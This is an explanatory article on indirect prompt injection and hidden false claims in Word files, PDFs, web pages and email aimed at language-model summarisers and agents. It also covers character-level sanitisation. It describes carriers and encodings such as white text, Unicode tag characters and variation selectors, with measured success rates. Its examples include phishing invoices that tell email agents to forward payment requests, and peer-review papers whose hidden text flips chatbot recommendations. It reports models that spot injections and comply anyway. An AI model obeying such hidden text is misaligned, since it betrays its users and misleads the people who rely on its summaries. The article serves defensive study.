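# Removing hidden text before a language model reads a document, and checking its summary against the source

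## What hidden content is and where the two checks sit

Hidden content is text in a file or message that a person viewing it normally does not see, such as white letters on a white page. Office documents, PDFs, web pages and emails have many other places to put such text, and most of them exist for ordinary reasons. For example, a presenter keeps notes under a slide, and a web designer adds a description of an image for blind readers. When a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, summarises a document, it usually works from text that other software has extracted from the file, and that text can include hidden content.

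Hidden text can make a summary wrong in two ways. It may state something false, which the model reports as part of the document, or it may contain an instruction, which the model follows instead of the user's request. Security researchers call the second case indirect prompt injection, where someone with no access to the AI system places instructions in material that the system will later process.

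The first defence, sanitisation, removes or neutralises hidden content before the model receives the input. The second, a support check, runs after the model has finished and tests whether a version of the source, called the reference text, backs each statement in the summary.

### One document on its way to a summary

Li (2026) built a Microsoft Word test file for *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*. A person who opens it sees a compliance report, but the file also contains a sentence that Word does not display. The hidden sentence falsely claims that the company has a SOC 2 Type II certification, which is the result of an outside audit of security controls.

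A Word file is a ZIP archive of files in XML, a markup language that stores text together with display instructions. The false sentence is marked with an instruction to hide it. That hidden stretch of text is the carrier, meaning the place or device that holds the hidden text.

Before an application gives the report to a model, it runs a parser, also called an extractor. The extracted text is everything the parser pulls out of the file, whether displayed or not, while the visible text is what a person can read on the displayed page. Two popular parsers, markitdown and python-docx, return the false sentence as ordinary report content, so nothing in the extracted text distinguishes it from the sentences around it any more.

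The application then combines its standing instructions, the user's request and the extracted text into a single prompt, and the model writes a summary from it. The person reading the summary may never have opened the file, or may be relying on a colleague who looked at it in Word and found nothing wrong. Li sees the most danger in the second case, where one person checks the file and another relies on the summary.

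In October 2026 Li uploaded a file with a hidden false claim to four chat assistants, ten times each, with the request "Summarize this file". Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot repeated the claim in all ten trials without noting any discrepancy, while ChatGPT never repeated it. The companies do not document how they extract text from uploads, so these results alone cannot show whether ChatGPT's parser removed the claim or its model received the claim and did not repeat it.

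### Where extracted text and visible text part company

The gap arises because a person views the file in one program and the model receives text extracted by another. To measure it, Li planted unique marker strings in the places where Office files can hold text, ran ten widely used extractors and searched their output for the markers. In 31 places, the output of at least one extractor differed from what a person sees. In 19 of these, extractors returned text that a person doesn't see, such as hidden spreadsheet rows or text boxes beyond the edge of a slide. In the other 12, they dropped text that a person can read, including footers and footnotes.

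Visible text can also reach the model in a different form. In Li's example, a budget spreadsheet stores its total as 1,000,000, but Excel shows $1,000 because the number format displays thousands. Six of the seven spreadsheet extractors pass on 1,000,000. Nothing in the file has been hidden, so a tool that looks for hidden text has nothing to remove.

PDFs have the same problem for a different reason. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, explain that the format separates drawing text from extracting it. To draw a character, a viewer takes a shape from the font. To extract it, a parser can consult a separate table, included for search and accessibility, that assigns a letter to each character code. The PDF standard does not require the table to agree with the shapes, so a page can show one word and yield another when parsed. The order of the text can also differ,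 because a parser that follows the order of the drawing commands may read down a column where a person reads across. Liu and Ming confirmed 25 such gaps between display and extraction, each of which produced a mismatch in at least one of 16 PDF tools. They also tested seven commercial LLM services in March 2026. On each service, between 12 and 21 of the gaps worked at least once in ten calls.

Their formal version of the problem helps place the defences. Let *V(D)* be the set of claims a person can read in document *D*, and *X(D)* the set of claims in the extracted text. A claim is material if it changes the correct summary or answer. Extraction is sound if *X(D)* contains no material claim that is missing from *V(D)* or contradicts it. It is complete if it keeps every claim in *V(D)* whose absence would change the result of the task. The false certification breaks soundness, and a dropped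 footer can break completeness. The budget breaks both because a wrong figure replaces the right one. The same two conditions apply to the model's output, *M(D, q)*, where *q* is the user's request.

Some applications avoid these problems by giving the model an image of each page. Most use text extraction instead because Li estimates that the image method costs roughly a hundred times as much. A service may also use different methods for different documents. Liu and Ming observed one web chat product in which extracted content was absent for short PDFs but present for longer ones.

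### Why a model may obey the text it summarises

A hidden false claim can end up in the summary even if the model has no special weakness, because the model's job is to report what the document states and it cannot distinguish hidden statements from visible ones. Following an instruction found in the document is a different failure, which comes from the way LLMs take in text.

David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by passing the field's contents to the database in a way that guarantees it will never treat them as a command. LLMs have no equivalent safeguard, because a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of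 a word) from all the text so far, including both a recruiter's instruction to score a CV and whatever the candidate wrote in it. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) describes this as the lack of a "hard architectural isolation boundary" between instructions and data.

Developers label parts of a prompt as the user's text or outside material, and they train models to respect those labels. But Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models infer who is speaking largely from how a passage sounds, even when its label contradicts that inference. David C doubts that anyone will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection, and advises developers to limit both the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage it can do. Even a complete fix for prompt injection would leave the false certification in the summary, because the certification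 gives no instruction.

### Where the two checks sit

Sanitisation belongs between the file and the prompt. For most carriers it has to begin in the file itself, because the colour, size, position or display setting that hides a sentence from a person is lost when an extractor returns plain text. Invisible characters are an exception, since they can survive extraction. Access to this formatting is the main advantage of working on the input. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, a paper on a detection tool of that name, points out that a text-only filter cannot distinguish a document that hides an instruction from one that prints it openly. Murray's own paper quotes many such instructions in plain view, and a text filter could well flag it.

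The input step gives no information about what the model will do. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* treats the presence of an injection and the success of an attack as separate events, and sanitisation can address only the first. Sanitisation also cannot determine intent from the fact that text is hidden. In a sample of public files, Li found speaker notes in 71% of presentations and text formatted as hidden in 7% of Word documents, so a rule that raised an alert at every piece of hidden text would mostly produce false alarms.

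The support check sits between the model and the reader. It compares a finished summary with a reference text, without using any information about fonts, colours or carriers. It can therefore catch an unsupported statement whatever its origin, including one that the model made up. But the check is only as good as its reference text. The summary of Li's compliance report passes if the application checks it against the extracted text, which contains the false certification, but fails if the application checks it against the visible text.

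The two defences are therefore less independent than their positions suggest. In Liu and Ming's terms, sanitisation tries to bring *X(D)* back to *V(D)* before the model runs, and the support check afterwards tests whether *M(D, q)* is sound. Both need an accurate account of *V(D)*, and if they take it from the same faulty parser, they will share its mistakes.

A support check is also unlikely to catch omissions. Another of Li's test files is a manual whose footer gives a maximum safe pressure of 80 psi. If the parser skips the footer, every sentence of the summary can be correct even though the limit is missing. A hidden request to leave out a paper's weaknesses could have a similar effect.

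### From white text to the manuscripts of 2025

Showing people one thing and software another is older than LLMs. Website owners have long hidden text in their pages to rank higher in search results, a practice known as cloaking. Murray credits an earlier cloaking detector with the idea of comparing a page's two versions. In the PDF Mirage attack, which *CrackedPDFs* (2026) describes as predating current LLM systems, online services extracted different content from a PDF than readers saw.

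Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced the term indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*, first posted in February 2023. They found that instructions on a web page could affect Microsoft's Bing Chat without being visible to the user, and they listed wrong summaries of documents and emails among the threats. The best-known early case followed in March, when Mark Riedl added a line in white text to an academic profile page, asking Bing to mention that Riedl was a time travel expert. Bing did so when it answered questions about Riedl, according to a passage by the programmer Simon Willison quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The game theory of prompt injections* (2023).

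CVs came next, although the first reports only partly fit the new pattern. In *Hacking AI Resume Screening with Text in a White Font*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2023) summarised a Washington Post story about applicants who pasted keywords or the whole job advertisement into their CVs in white. They were targeting software that matches words, and a list of keywords contains no instructions. Fortune (2024) described the trick as years old and newly revived. Murray later collected dozens of CVs with hidden text written for a language model, nearly all of which asked it to recommend hiring the applicant.

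In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* reported that 17 manuscripts on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before formal review, contained hidden requests for a good review. Their lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries. The requests were one to three sentences long, in white or extremely small type. A co-author at KAIST in South Korea said inserting the request was inappropriate and the paper would be withdrawn, while a co-author at Waseda University in Japan defended the practice as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI.

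Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched arXiv for typical phrases on 7 July and found 18 manuscripts with hidden prompts. Ten contained only a request for a positive review, three a request for acceptance, and two both. The remaining three gave detailed instructions on which strengths to praise and which trivial weaknesses to admit. The same search on four other preprint sites found nothing. A keyword search finds only the wordings it includes, so 18 is a minimum. Hidden text is also unusually easy to detect on arXiv. *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (Blog of the APA, 2025) notes that anyone can download a paper's source files, where the command that turns the text white is visible.

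Lin rejects the Waseda defence because a real trap for reviewers would expose the AI without helping the author, and these instructions all helped the author. The organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) made the same distinction in a 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025). They compared hidden requests for praise to bribery but accepted hidden prompts meant to detect reviewers' use of LLMs.

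A year later ICML set such a trap too. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers drew two phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in each PDF to use both in the review. They detected LLM use in 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use LLMs, and rejected 497 papers as a result. Other people hide text to protect or track their own work. Murray found a book chapter with a hidden instruction to tell readers that a chatbot had taken the information from a particular website, and a web page with a hidden instruction that would alert its author when an LLM read the page.

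A sanitiser can remove all of these regardless of who wrote them or why, but assigning blame is harder. The NeurIPS conference used hidden prompts of its own in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) describes how one reviewer, the computer scientist Sören Auer, exposed a prompt by converting a PDF to Word. He rejected the paper because he assumed its authors had planted the prompt, then removed the flag after finding hidden prompts in a second paper and seeing other researchers discuss them online.

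## Working out where hidden instructions come from and how often models follow them

An application's risk from hidden instructions depends first on where its documents come from. Hidden instructions are rare in web pages chosen at random, but the organisers of ICML 2026 put one in every submitted PDF. The risk also depends on whether the extractor passes the instruction on and whether the model follows it.

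### Hidden instructions on the open web

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) provide the most useful count for the web in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion URLs, about half of the October 2025 edition of the public web archive Common Crawl, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They added pages from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. About half of the 31,206 matches were harmless, such as tutorials and news articles that quote an injection. The other 15,387 were confirmed injections, found on 11,722 pages.

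Common Crawl supplied 9,676 of those pages, or about eight per million searched. They came from only 285 of its 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), because an operator who adds an instruction to a site's template puts it on every page.

Site operators wrote 81% of the Common Crawl injections. Another 18% were in material that other people post on a platform, such as job advertisements, and 2% were in users' comments. Most of the people who wrote them seem to object to companies collecting their pages. The most common wording, an instruction to return random numbers, appears 3,504 times. Across the whole collection, 8,894 injections are meant to disrupt the reader's AI system, 4,093 to protect personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 to expose automated visitors, with some counted under more than one aim.

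People who rely on summaries have more to fear from injections that promote a person, product or source than from those that try to extract secrets. The collection contains 1,521 promotional injections, including 502 that demand a positive review and 48 that try to promote a job candidate, but only 13 that try to extract secrets.

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the wordings into 363 templates, 54 of which cover 95% of cases. This concentration is partly a product of the method, because a search for known phrases finds texts that resemble one another and misses requests worded differently. A filter for the 54 templates would be easy to build, but it may catch less than 95% of all hidden instructions.

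About 87% of the injections were not visible to a person. Of the total, 10,779 (70%) were in places that a browser never displays on the page. The other 4,608 were in ordinary page elements, so the researchers loaded those pages in an automated browser in January 2026. They found 2,703 injections hidden by styling and 236 that were visible. Another 1,583 had disappeared since October, and 86 were on pages that would not load. Without the cases that could not be checked, the hidden share rises to 98%.

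That share may be somewhat too high. The researchers counted text as hidden when its contrast with the background fell below 4.5 to 1, the minimum that accessibility guidelines set for normal text. Grey lettering just under that limit is hard to read but still visible. They also counted text outside the visible part of the window, some of which a reader might reach by scrolling.

The total, however, is a lower bound. The search could not find instructions in other languages, in disguised spelling, in images or in wordings not on the phrase list. Common Crawl holds few pages that require a login, and a site that shows its injection only to AI agents would have given the archive a clean page. The search also did not cover hidden false statements that contain no instruction, like the certification in Li's compliance report.

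The injections tend to stay in place. Among pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained one at that time. Khodayari and colleagues also cite a Google analysis that found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. Injections are less common among the 10,000 most popular sites and much more common beyond the first 100,000, although job listings and shopping sites have higher rates even among highly ranked sites.

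### Why half of them seldom reach a summariser

Most of these carriers exist for software, and the largest group sits outside the page altogether.

| Where the instruction sits | What that place is normally for | Injections |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP headers | Technical details that a server sends ahead of the page | 7,887 |
| Page elements | The ordinary text, links and images of the page | 4,608 |
| Structured data | Machine-readable details, mostly for search engines | 1,996 |
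| Comments | Programmers' notes in the page's code | 675 |
| Page metadata | Titles, descriptions and previews of links | 221 |

When a browser requests a page, the server sends headers, which give details such as the file type, and then the body, which contains the page itself. Site operators can invent their own headers. More than four in five of the header injections used a header named X-AI, which has no standard meaning.

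A summariser normally extracts text from the body and discards the headers, so an instruction in the headers never enters the prompt. Of the four page formats Khodayari and colleagues tested on their models, only the raw server response included headers. The exception would be an agent that reads the headers because it fetches pages with a developer's tool and takes in everything the tool prints.

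Without the headers, Common Crawl yields about 6,700 injections in 1.2 billion URLs, or fewer than six per million. If a model followed one in ten of these, it would produce an altered summary roughly once in every two million pages.

That estimate holds only for pages picked at random and for the wordings the search looked for. People ask for summaries when they are comparing sellers, job candidates or products, and the people who write those pages gain most from a favourable summary. A recruiter's CVs or a company's incoming invoices need a separate count, using a sample of real files.

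### Hidden text in email

The largest figures for hidden text in email mostly count text that isn't instructions. Microsoft (2026) searched for prompt injections written in Unicode tag characters, which are invisible counterparts of ordinary letters, digits and punctuation. An early version of its detection rule matched the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, because each contains a string of these characters. The corrected rule found phishing emails about finance. The senders had split words such as "funding" with invisible characters so that a spam filter searching for the word would miss it.

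Detections rose from about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 to more than 1.3 million the next day, according to The News International's *Microsoft finds phishers using AI prompt-injection trick* (2026). Treating the 1.3 million as a count of prompt injections would greatly overstate the danger.

OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026) reports that Barracuda, an email security company, found another million or more phishing emails with hidden text. The text was harmless filler, meant to make the message look innocent to a filter. An interviewee described the same trick to IT Brew, citing passages about sportswear and a love story in tiny type. He had counted a few dozen distinct cases in one week and had not seen the trick work. The filler contains no instructions for a model, but a summariser that receives it may still include it in the summary,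 for example by reporting that an invoice discusses sportswear.

Other emails do contain instructions, addressed to the security software. A fake Booking.com invoice from September 2025 contained hidden instructions for an LLM to classify it as benign, according to SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners*. Scholten and Filar, who work for the email security company Sublime Security, wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (June 2026) that almost all the prompt injections the company had seen in real use were attempts of this kind.

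Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* uses "indirect" only for attacks on filters and calls an attack on an email assistant "direct", although both are indirect in the usual sense.

Reports of hidden instructions for email assistants go back at least to Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025), and two detailed cases followed in October 2026. Barracuda described the first on 7 October, and *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) summarised its research. The email looked like internal correspondence because it came from a public-sector domain and had the same sender and recipient address. A password-protected attachment was meant to trap the human reader. The hidden instruction could lead an assistant to describe the email as legitimate or urgent in its summary, drawing back a reader who had overlooked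 it.

According to Barracuda, instructions are often hidden in HTML comments, text made invisible by styling, zero-width characters and Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits. In one of its examples, an invoice contained an instruction for the assistant to add a false priority task to the summary, which was to change a supplier's payment details.

Sublime Security observed the second campaign on 22 October. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes invoices for around $88,000, made to look as if they came from a cybersecurity company. The senders posed as the founder or chief executive of the target company, wrote to its financial controller and offered a discount that was about to expire.

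The attack hid an instruction in Unicode tag characters inside an HTML element with white, one-pixel text and no height or width. The decoded instruction was for an email agent to forward the message, with its PDF, to what looked like an accounts-payable address. A sanitiser could stop this attack by dropping the invisible element or by deleting the tag characters.

When Sublime Security tried the message on several models, some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in the summary, and some recognised the injection and advised the user to report it. A summary that repeats the instruction without obeying it is a nuisance, but an agent with permission to send mail could have emailed the invoice to someone who handles payments.

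Neither case shows how common such attacks are. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign it described was, and Trent did not report any agent forwarding an invoice. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email* (May 2026) reports at most a handful of confirmed victims of prompt injection. All three companies sell protection against these attacks, which makes their modest claims about victims easier to believe. Email still deserves more caution than the average web page because anyone can send a message to a chosen person and tailor it to that person's work.

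### How often models follow what they receive

The rate at which models follow hidden instructions in laboratory tests ranges from below 1% to 100%, largely because the researchers tested very different things. In *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, Verma and Yadav (2025) made two versions of about 140 web pages, one clean and one with an instruction hidden in one of eight ways. They gave each page's full HTML and displayed text to Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Google's smaller Gemma 9B, and asked for a one-paragraph summary. They judged success by reading the summaries, because the similarity scores they also calculated can miss subtle changes. Scout followed the instruction on 41 of 140 pages (29%) and Gemma on 22 (16%).

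How often an instruction succeeded depended heavily on where it was hidden in the page. Instructions in the page's description tag succeeded 17 times on Scout and 6 times on Gemma. Those in HTML comments succeeded 12 and 7 times, those in fully transparent text 10 and 9 times, and those in a hidden script twice on Scout and never on Gemma. Instructions in the other four places, which included image descriptions and elements set not to display, never succeeded.

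Verma and Yadav chose the carrier at random for each page, so each carrier was tested on only about 17 or 18 pages. Scout may therefore have obeyed almost every instruction in a description tag, and the 29% average is a poor guide to the rate for any single carrier. The paper does not explain why instructions in comments worked and those in undisplayed elements failed, although the full HTML contained both. The one instruction it quotes asked for a summary in the style of a pirate, which a reader would notice immediately. An instruction to subtly change a figure might succeed more or less often.

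Real injections from the web succeeded much less often. Khodayari and colleagues gave 13 models a sample of 100 from their collection and asked for a summary of each page. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models that received plain text. Models probably follow a larger share of the injections that reach them. The researchers used the same 100 pages for every format, and a page's plain text leaves out any instruction in its headers, so in some of the failed trials the model never received the injection.

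### The peer review experiments

The highest rates come from tests of simulated peer review, where the hidden text fitted the task exactly. In *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models* (JAMA Network Open, 2026), Choi, Jun and colleagues used four versions of one urology paper, three with deliberate flaws. They added a sentence in white text that praised the article and recommended acceptance without revision. Three small commercial models, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini, reviewed each version 30 times per condition.

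When the request for a review was neutral, the share of recommendations to accept rose from 0% to nearly 100% on all three models. The average score Gemini gave rose from 2.5 to the maximum of 5. The share of reviews that identified every planted flaw fell from 18.9% to 8.5%.

With a stricter prompt that encouraged criticism, the acceptance rate stayed at 100% for Claude and Gemini. It stayed near 0% for GPT-4o mini, but that model gave higher scores and recommended only minor revision for every manuscript. The hidden sentence was worded as a reviewer's opinion and contained no command. Its success is consistent with Ye and colleagues' finding that models identify the speaker by how a passage sounds.

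The acceptance rate rose from 0% to nearly 100%, but Claude 3 Haiku's judgement changed less than this suggests. It already gave the paper 4 out of 5 without the hidden text, so a small change was enough for it to accept the paper. Thirty repetitions show that a model behaves consistently on one paper, but they give little information about other papers.

The acceptance rate without injections varies a great deal between studies. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated* (2025), which used papers from a 2024 machine learning conference, also reached acceptance rates of up to 100% with simple injections, but many of the models it tested accepted more than 95% of papers without them.

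Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, tested whether hidden text could reverse a model's first answer. They uploaded 180 medical manuscripts to four chatbots in July and August 2025 and recorded whether each chatbot recommended acceptance or rejection. They then added instructions in white text to recommend the opposite. In a third round, they told the chatbot to ignore and report any recommendation inside the manuscript.

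| Chatbot | Reversed its recommendation | Reversed it despite the warning | Noticed the hidden text when warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 99.4% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.8% | 85.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 83.3% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 57.2% | 38.9% | 98.8% |

Overall, the hidden text reversed 84.4% of recommendations, and 76.8% with the warning in place. Claude Opus 4 detected the text almost every time but still reversed its answer in more than a third of cases, so an alert from the model doesn't prove that the rest of its output is sound. Khodayari and colleagues also found six trials in which a model identified the injection and complied anyway.

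The chatbots had initially accepted most manuscripts, so 643 of the 720 hidden requests were for rejection, whereas real authors want acceptance. Of the 77 requests for acceptance, 58 (75%) succeeded without the warning and 31 (40%) with it. The warning therefore helped more against the requests authors actually hide than the overall figures suggest, although 77 cases are few and nearly half come from Claude. The study also did not repeat the first round without hidden text, which would have shown how often a chatbot's decision changes even when no request is hidden.

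### How far the older results still apply

All the models in the peer review experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so their rates can't be assumed to apply to current products. Khodayari and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed-2.0-mini. Together, these two followed an injection in 5 of 800 trials (0.6%) and explicitly pointed one out in 25%.

Better models explain only part of the gap between 84% and 0.6%. Large open models, including Llama 3.1 70B from 2024, followed only 1.2% of the same web injections. The injections were also weak. Many asked for something absurd, such as millions of repetitions of the word "cabbage", and they were written for any machine that read the page. Tomazini and colleagues instead wrote a polite request that matched what the user had asked for. A model that rarely follows stock phrases from the web may therefore still follow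 instructions in an email written for one company's accounts department.

The mixed reactions to the invoice fraud show that resistance still depended on the model in October 2026. An attack success rate also measures only how often models follow instructions, not how they handle hidden false claims like those Li tested.

Trent recommends testing the whole system by sending messages with known injections to a test mailbox connected to the agent and confirming that the agent doesn't forward or act on them. An equivalent test for a summariser would use ordinary documents from the real workload, with a harmless hidden instruction in some and a hidden false statement in others. Unlike a developer's figure for the model alone, the result will cover the parser and the model together.

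## Removing invisible characters and normalising look-alike letters

Invisible characters are the easiest carrier of hidden text for a sanitiser to remove. A basic filter takes a few lines of code and can find them even in plain extracted text. Writing a good one is harder, because many of these characters have ordinary uses and one cleaning step can undo another.

Look-alike letters, such as a Cyrillic о inside an English word, are visible to people, but a program that searches for the English word will not find it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection techniques, lists both invisible characters and look-alike letters under obfuscation, which "exploits the gap between what defenses inspect and what the model can read".

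### Which characters are invisible

Unicode, the standard that nearly all software uses for text, gives every character a number called a code point. Programmers write it as U+ followed by hexadecimal digits, so the letter A is U+0041. These are the main classes of code points that normally display as nothing:

| Class | Code points | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-width spaces | U+200B, U+2060, U+FEFF | Allowing or preventing a line break, marking the start of a file |
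| Joiners | U+200C, U+200D | Separating or connecting letters in Persian and Indic scripts, combining emoji |
| Tag characters | U+E0000 to U+E007F | The flags of England, Scotland and Wales |
| Variation selectors | U+FE00 to U+FE0F, U+E0100 to U+E01EF | Choosing between forms of an emoji or a Chinese character |
| Direction controls | U+061C, U+200E, U+200F, U+202A to U+202E, U+2066 to U+2069 | Mixing Arabic or Hebrew with left-to-right text |
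| Other format characters | U+00AD, U+2061 to U+2064, U+206A to U+206F | Optional hyphens, invisible operators in formulas, obsolete controls |

Unicode also sorts characters into categories, and most of the characters in this table are in the "Format" category. A program can delete that whole category with one rule, but the rule misses variation selectors, which are in the same category as combining accents. It also misses a few blank characters that Unicode counts as letters, such as the Hangul filler, U+3164.

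There are 256 variation selectors, one for every possible value of a byte. *Sneaky Bits*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, explains that a string of them can therefore encode any data. The blog had already persuaded a few vendors to deal with tag characters in their programming interfaces, but a fix for tag characters alone leaves variation selectors in place.

Software that handles a text before it reaches a model rarely removes invisible characters. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) tested 130 of them as hidden marks that could later reveal whether a model had been trained on a text. All 130 survived copying from pages on LinkedIn, Reddit, Wikipedia and GitHub, and nine of ten tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens for a model, recognised every one. Far fewer survived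 in PDFs. With one common font, extraction returned 20 of the 130, and with another, only 2 were included in the file at all.

The researchers also asked three chatbots to repeat text containing the 130 invisible characters. When the text was pasted into the chat, DeepSeek and Le Chat returned all of them and ChatGPT returned 32. ChatGPT returned 33 from a text file, which would fit a filter that removes tag characters, since Unicode has assigned 97 of them and 130 minus 97 is 33. The test can't show whether ChatGPT dropped the missing characters before or after the model received them. Either way, a developer who relies on the provider's filter would still let some invisible characters through.

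### How a tag character stands for a letter

Tag characters are the easiest to decode because they copy ASCII, the character set that contains the English letters, digits and common punctuation. Each tag character's code point is that of its ASCII counterpart plus E0000 in hexadecimal. For example, H is U+0048 and i is U+0069, so their tag characters are U+E0048 and U+E0069. A page that contains these two tag characters in that order shows nothing at that spot, but a program that subtracts E0000 from each code point gets "Hi".

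Because of this regularity, a single range check finds every tag character. The same regularity means the filter must run before any step that discards information. If an old program stores each character in 16 bits and cuts off whatever doesn't fit, U+E0048 loses its leading E and becomes U+0048, an ordinary H. The hidden text is then plain English, and no later character filter can recognise it.

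A step that only drops unusual characters does less harm to the summary, but it destroys the evidence that someone put them there. trackr.live's *Invisible Unicode Tags Smuggle Instructions Past Your LLM Filter* recommends scanning the raw request as it enters the system, because application logs often contain only the cleaned prompt.

### How often models follow invisible instructions

The security researcher Riley Goodside first shared the tag-character technique on 11 January 2024 and demonstrated it on ChatGPT, according to Cisco's *Understanding and Mitigating Unicode Tag Prompt Injection*. The best measurement of its effect is in Graves's *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026). Graves wrote 30 trivia questions and added to each an invisible instruction to reply with a different word. The instruction was written either in tag characters or in a binary code made from two zero-width characters. Five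 models from OpenAI and Anthropic produced 8,308 outputs in total, with and without a tool for running Python programs. Graves counted a model as complying only if it gave the hidden answer and not the visible one.

Some prompts also contained a hint. The system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, told the model which code points to look for or gave it the complete decoding rule. The results depended almost entirely on the combination of tool and hint:

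| Condition | Share of answers that followed the invisible instruction |
|---|---|
| No tool, no hint | At most 1.1% for any model |
| Python tool, no hint | 0 to 11% |
| Python tool and a decoding hint | Up to 100% |

Most conditions had 90 trials, so a rate of 1.1% means one answer. A condition with no successes in 90 trials could still have a true rate of about 3%.

Averages across conditions are easy to misread. Claude Sonnet 4 complied in 71.2% of trials when it had the Python tool, but three of the four prompt types in that average included a hint. A stranger who writes a web page normally can't access the system prompt, so the rates without a hint are a better estimate of how often that attacker would succeed.

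The models also differed in which encoding worked on them. With the tool and a hint, Claude Opus 4 followed instructions hidden in tag characters every time and those in the zero-width code in 48 to 68% of trials. GPT-5.2 followed instructions in the zero-width code in about 70% of trials and almost never followed those in tag characters. A developer who tested GPT-5.2 with tag characters alone would wrongly conclude that invisible text had no effect on it. Graves suspects that the tokenisers explain the difference but did not test this.

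### What changes when the model can run code

Converting a long string of code points is difficult for a model that only predicts text, but a short program does it exactly. The compliant answers in Reverse CAPTCHA typically contained such a program, but without a hint the agent had no reason to write one.

The document itself can contain that reason. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection* describes a 2025 attack on a coding assistant in which the attacker used a short visible phrase to ask the assistant to decode what followed. The phrase made the attack more reliable. Users could see it, but few people read every line of a file before asking an assistant to explain it. The 0 to 11% range may therefore be too low for attacks that include such a phrase.

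For a summariser without tools, a character filter prevents a rare failure with almost no downside. It also keeps invisible text out of the summary, where some models reproduced it in the October 2026 invoice fraud. The filter is much more important for an agent that runs code. If the agent opens the original file with its own program, the program's output can carry the invisible characters into the prompt, so the filter has to clean the output of every tool as well as the first input. Where the task allows it, the agent should work on the cleaned copy and have no access to the original.

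Graves also suggests flagging programs that convert code points into letters. *ClawGuard* (2026), a paper on a security layer for agents, describes a related check on shell commands. The check searches each command for disguises such as hexadecimal, octal and Unicode escape codes, scores what it finds, and prompts the user to approve any command with a medium or high score. A program that subtracts E0000 from each character's code point doesn't need those escape codes, so detecting it would require a separate rule. That rule would also flag some harmless programs, because ordinary text processing uses the same arithmetic.

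### A cleaning order

It helps if a sanitiser makes two copies of a document. The model gets a reading copy, which stays as close as possible to what a person reads. A program that searches for suspicious phrases gets a scanning copy with every disguise removed, even if some meaning is lost, because the search works best on such text.

1. **Decode** HTML entities, the codes that web pages use for special characters, once.
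2. **Log** the class, number and position of every invisible character.
3. **Strip** the invisible characters that have no legitimate reason to be there.
4. **Normalise** both copies, the reading copy lightly and the scanning copy more thoroughly.
5. **Map** look-alike letters to Latin ones, in the scanning copy only.
6. **Rescan** both copies, and repeat from step 3 until nothing changes.

A web page might contain `dis&#8203;cоunt`, where the letter after the c is a Cyrillic о. The entity stands for U+200B, a zero-width space, so a person sees "discount". Decoding produces the invisible character, the log records it at position four, and stripping deletes it. Normalising doesn't change this word, but mapping replaces the Cyrillic letter, and the rescan finds "discount". If stripping came before decoding, it would leave the entity's seven visible characters in place, and decoding would then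 produce a zero-width space after the filter had finished.

The reading copy should be decoded only once because a browser decodes once. A tutorial about HTML may display an entity as an example, and a second pass would change that example. The scanning copy can be decoded further. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, report that the scanner they built for shopping agents handles look-alikes, zero-width characters, HTML entities and full-width letters but misses text in Base64 or URL encoding. For text with several layers of encoding, they recommend decoding and rescanning until nothing changes, but they have not tested this on such text. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) gives the general reason to rescan, that decoded content should count as untrusted until a check has reclassified it.

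The filter should log invisible characters before stripping them, because the log is the only remaining record of what it deleted. The log should store each character as a visible code, never as the raw character. *enclawed* (Metere, 2026), a paper on a security framework for AI assistants, reports a bug in which a line break inside hostile text could create a fake log entry.

A program should strip invisible characters before normalising, because an invisible character can stop normalisation from combining the characters on either side of it. For example, normalisation cannot merge an e and a combining accent into é if a zero-width space sits between them, and deleting the space afterwards leaves them unmerged. *Unicode Normalization Forms* (Unicode Consortium, 2026) states the general rule that joining two normalised strings may produce a string that is not in normal form. For the same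 reason, a program that cleans a document in pieces should normalise again after joining them.

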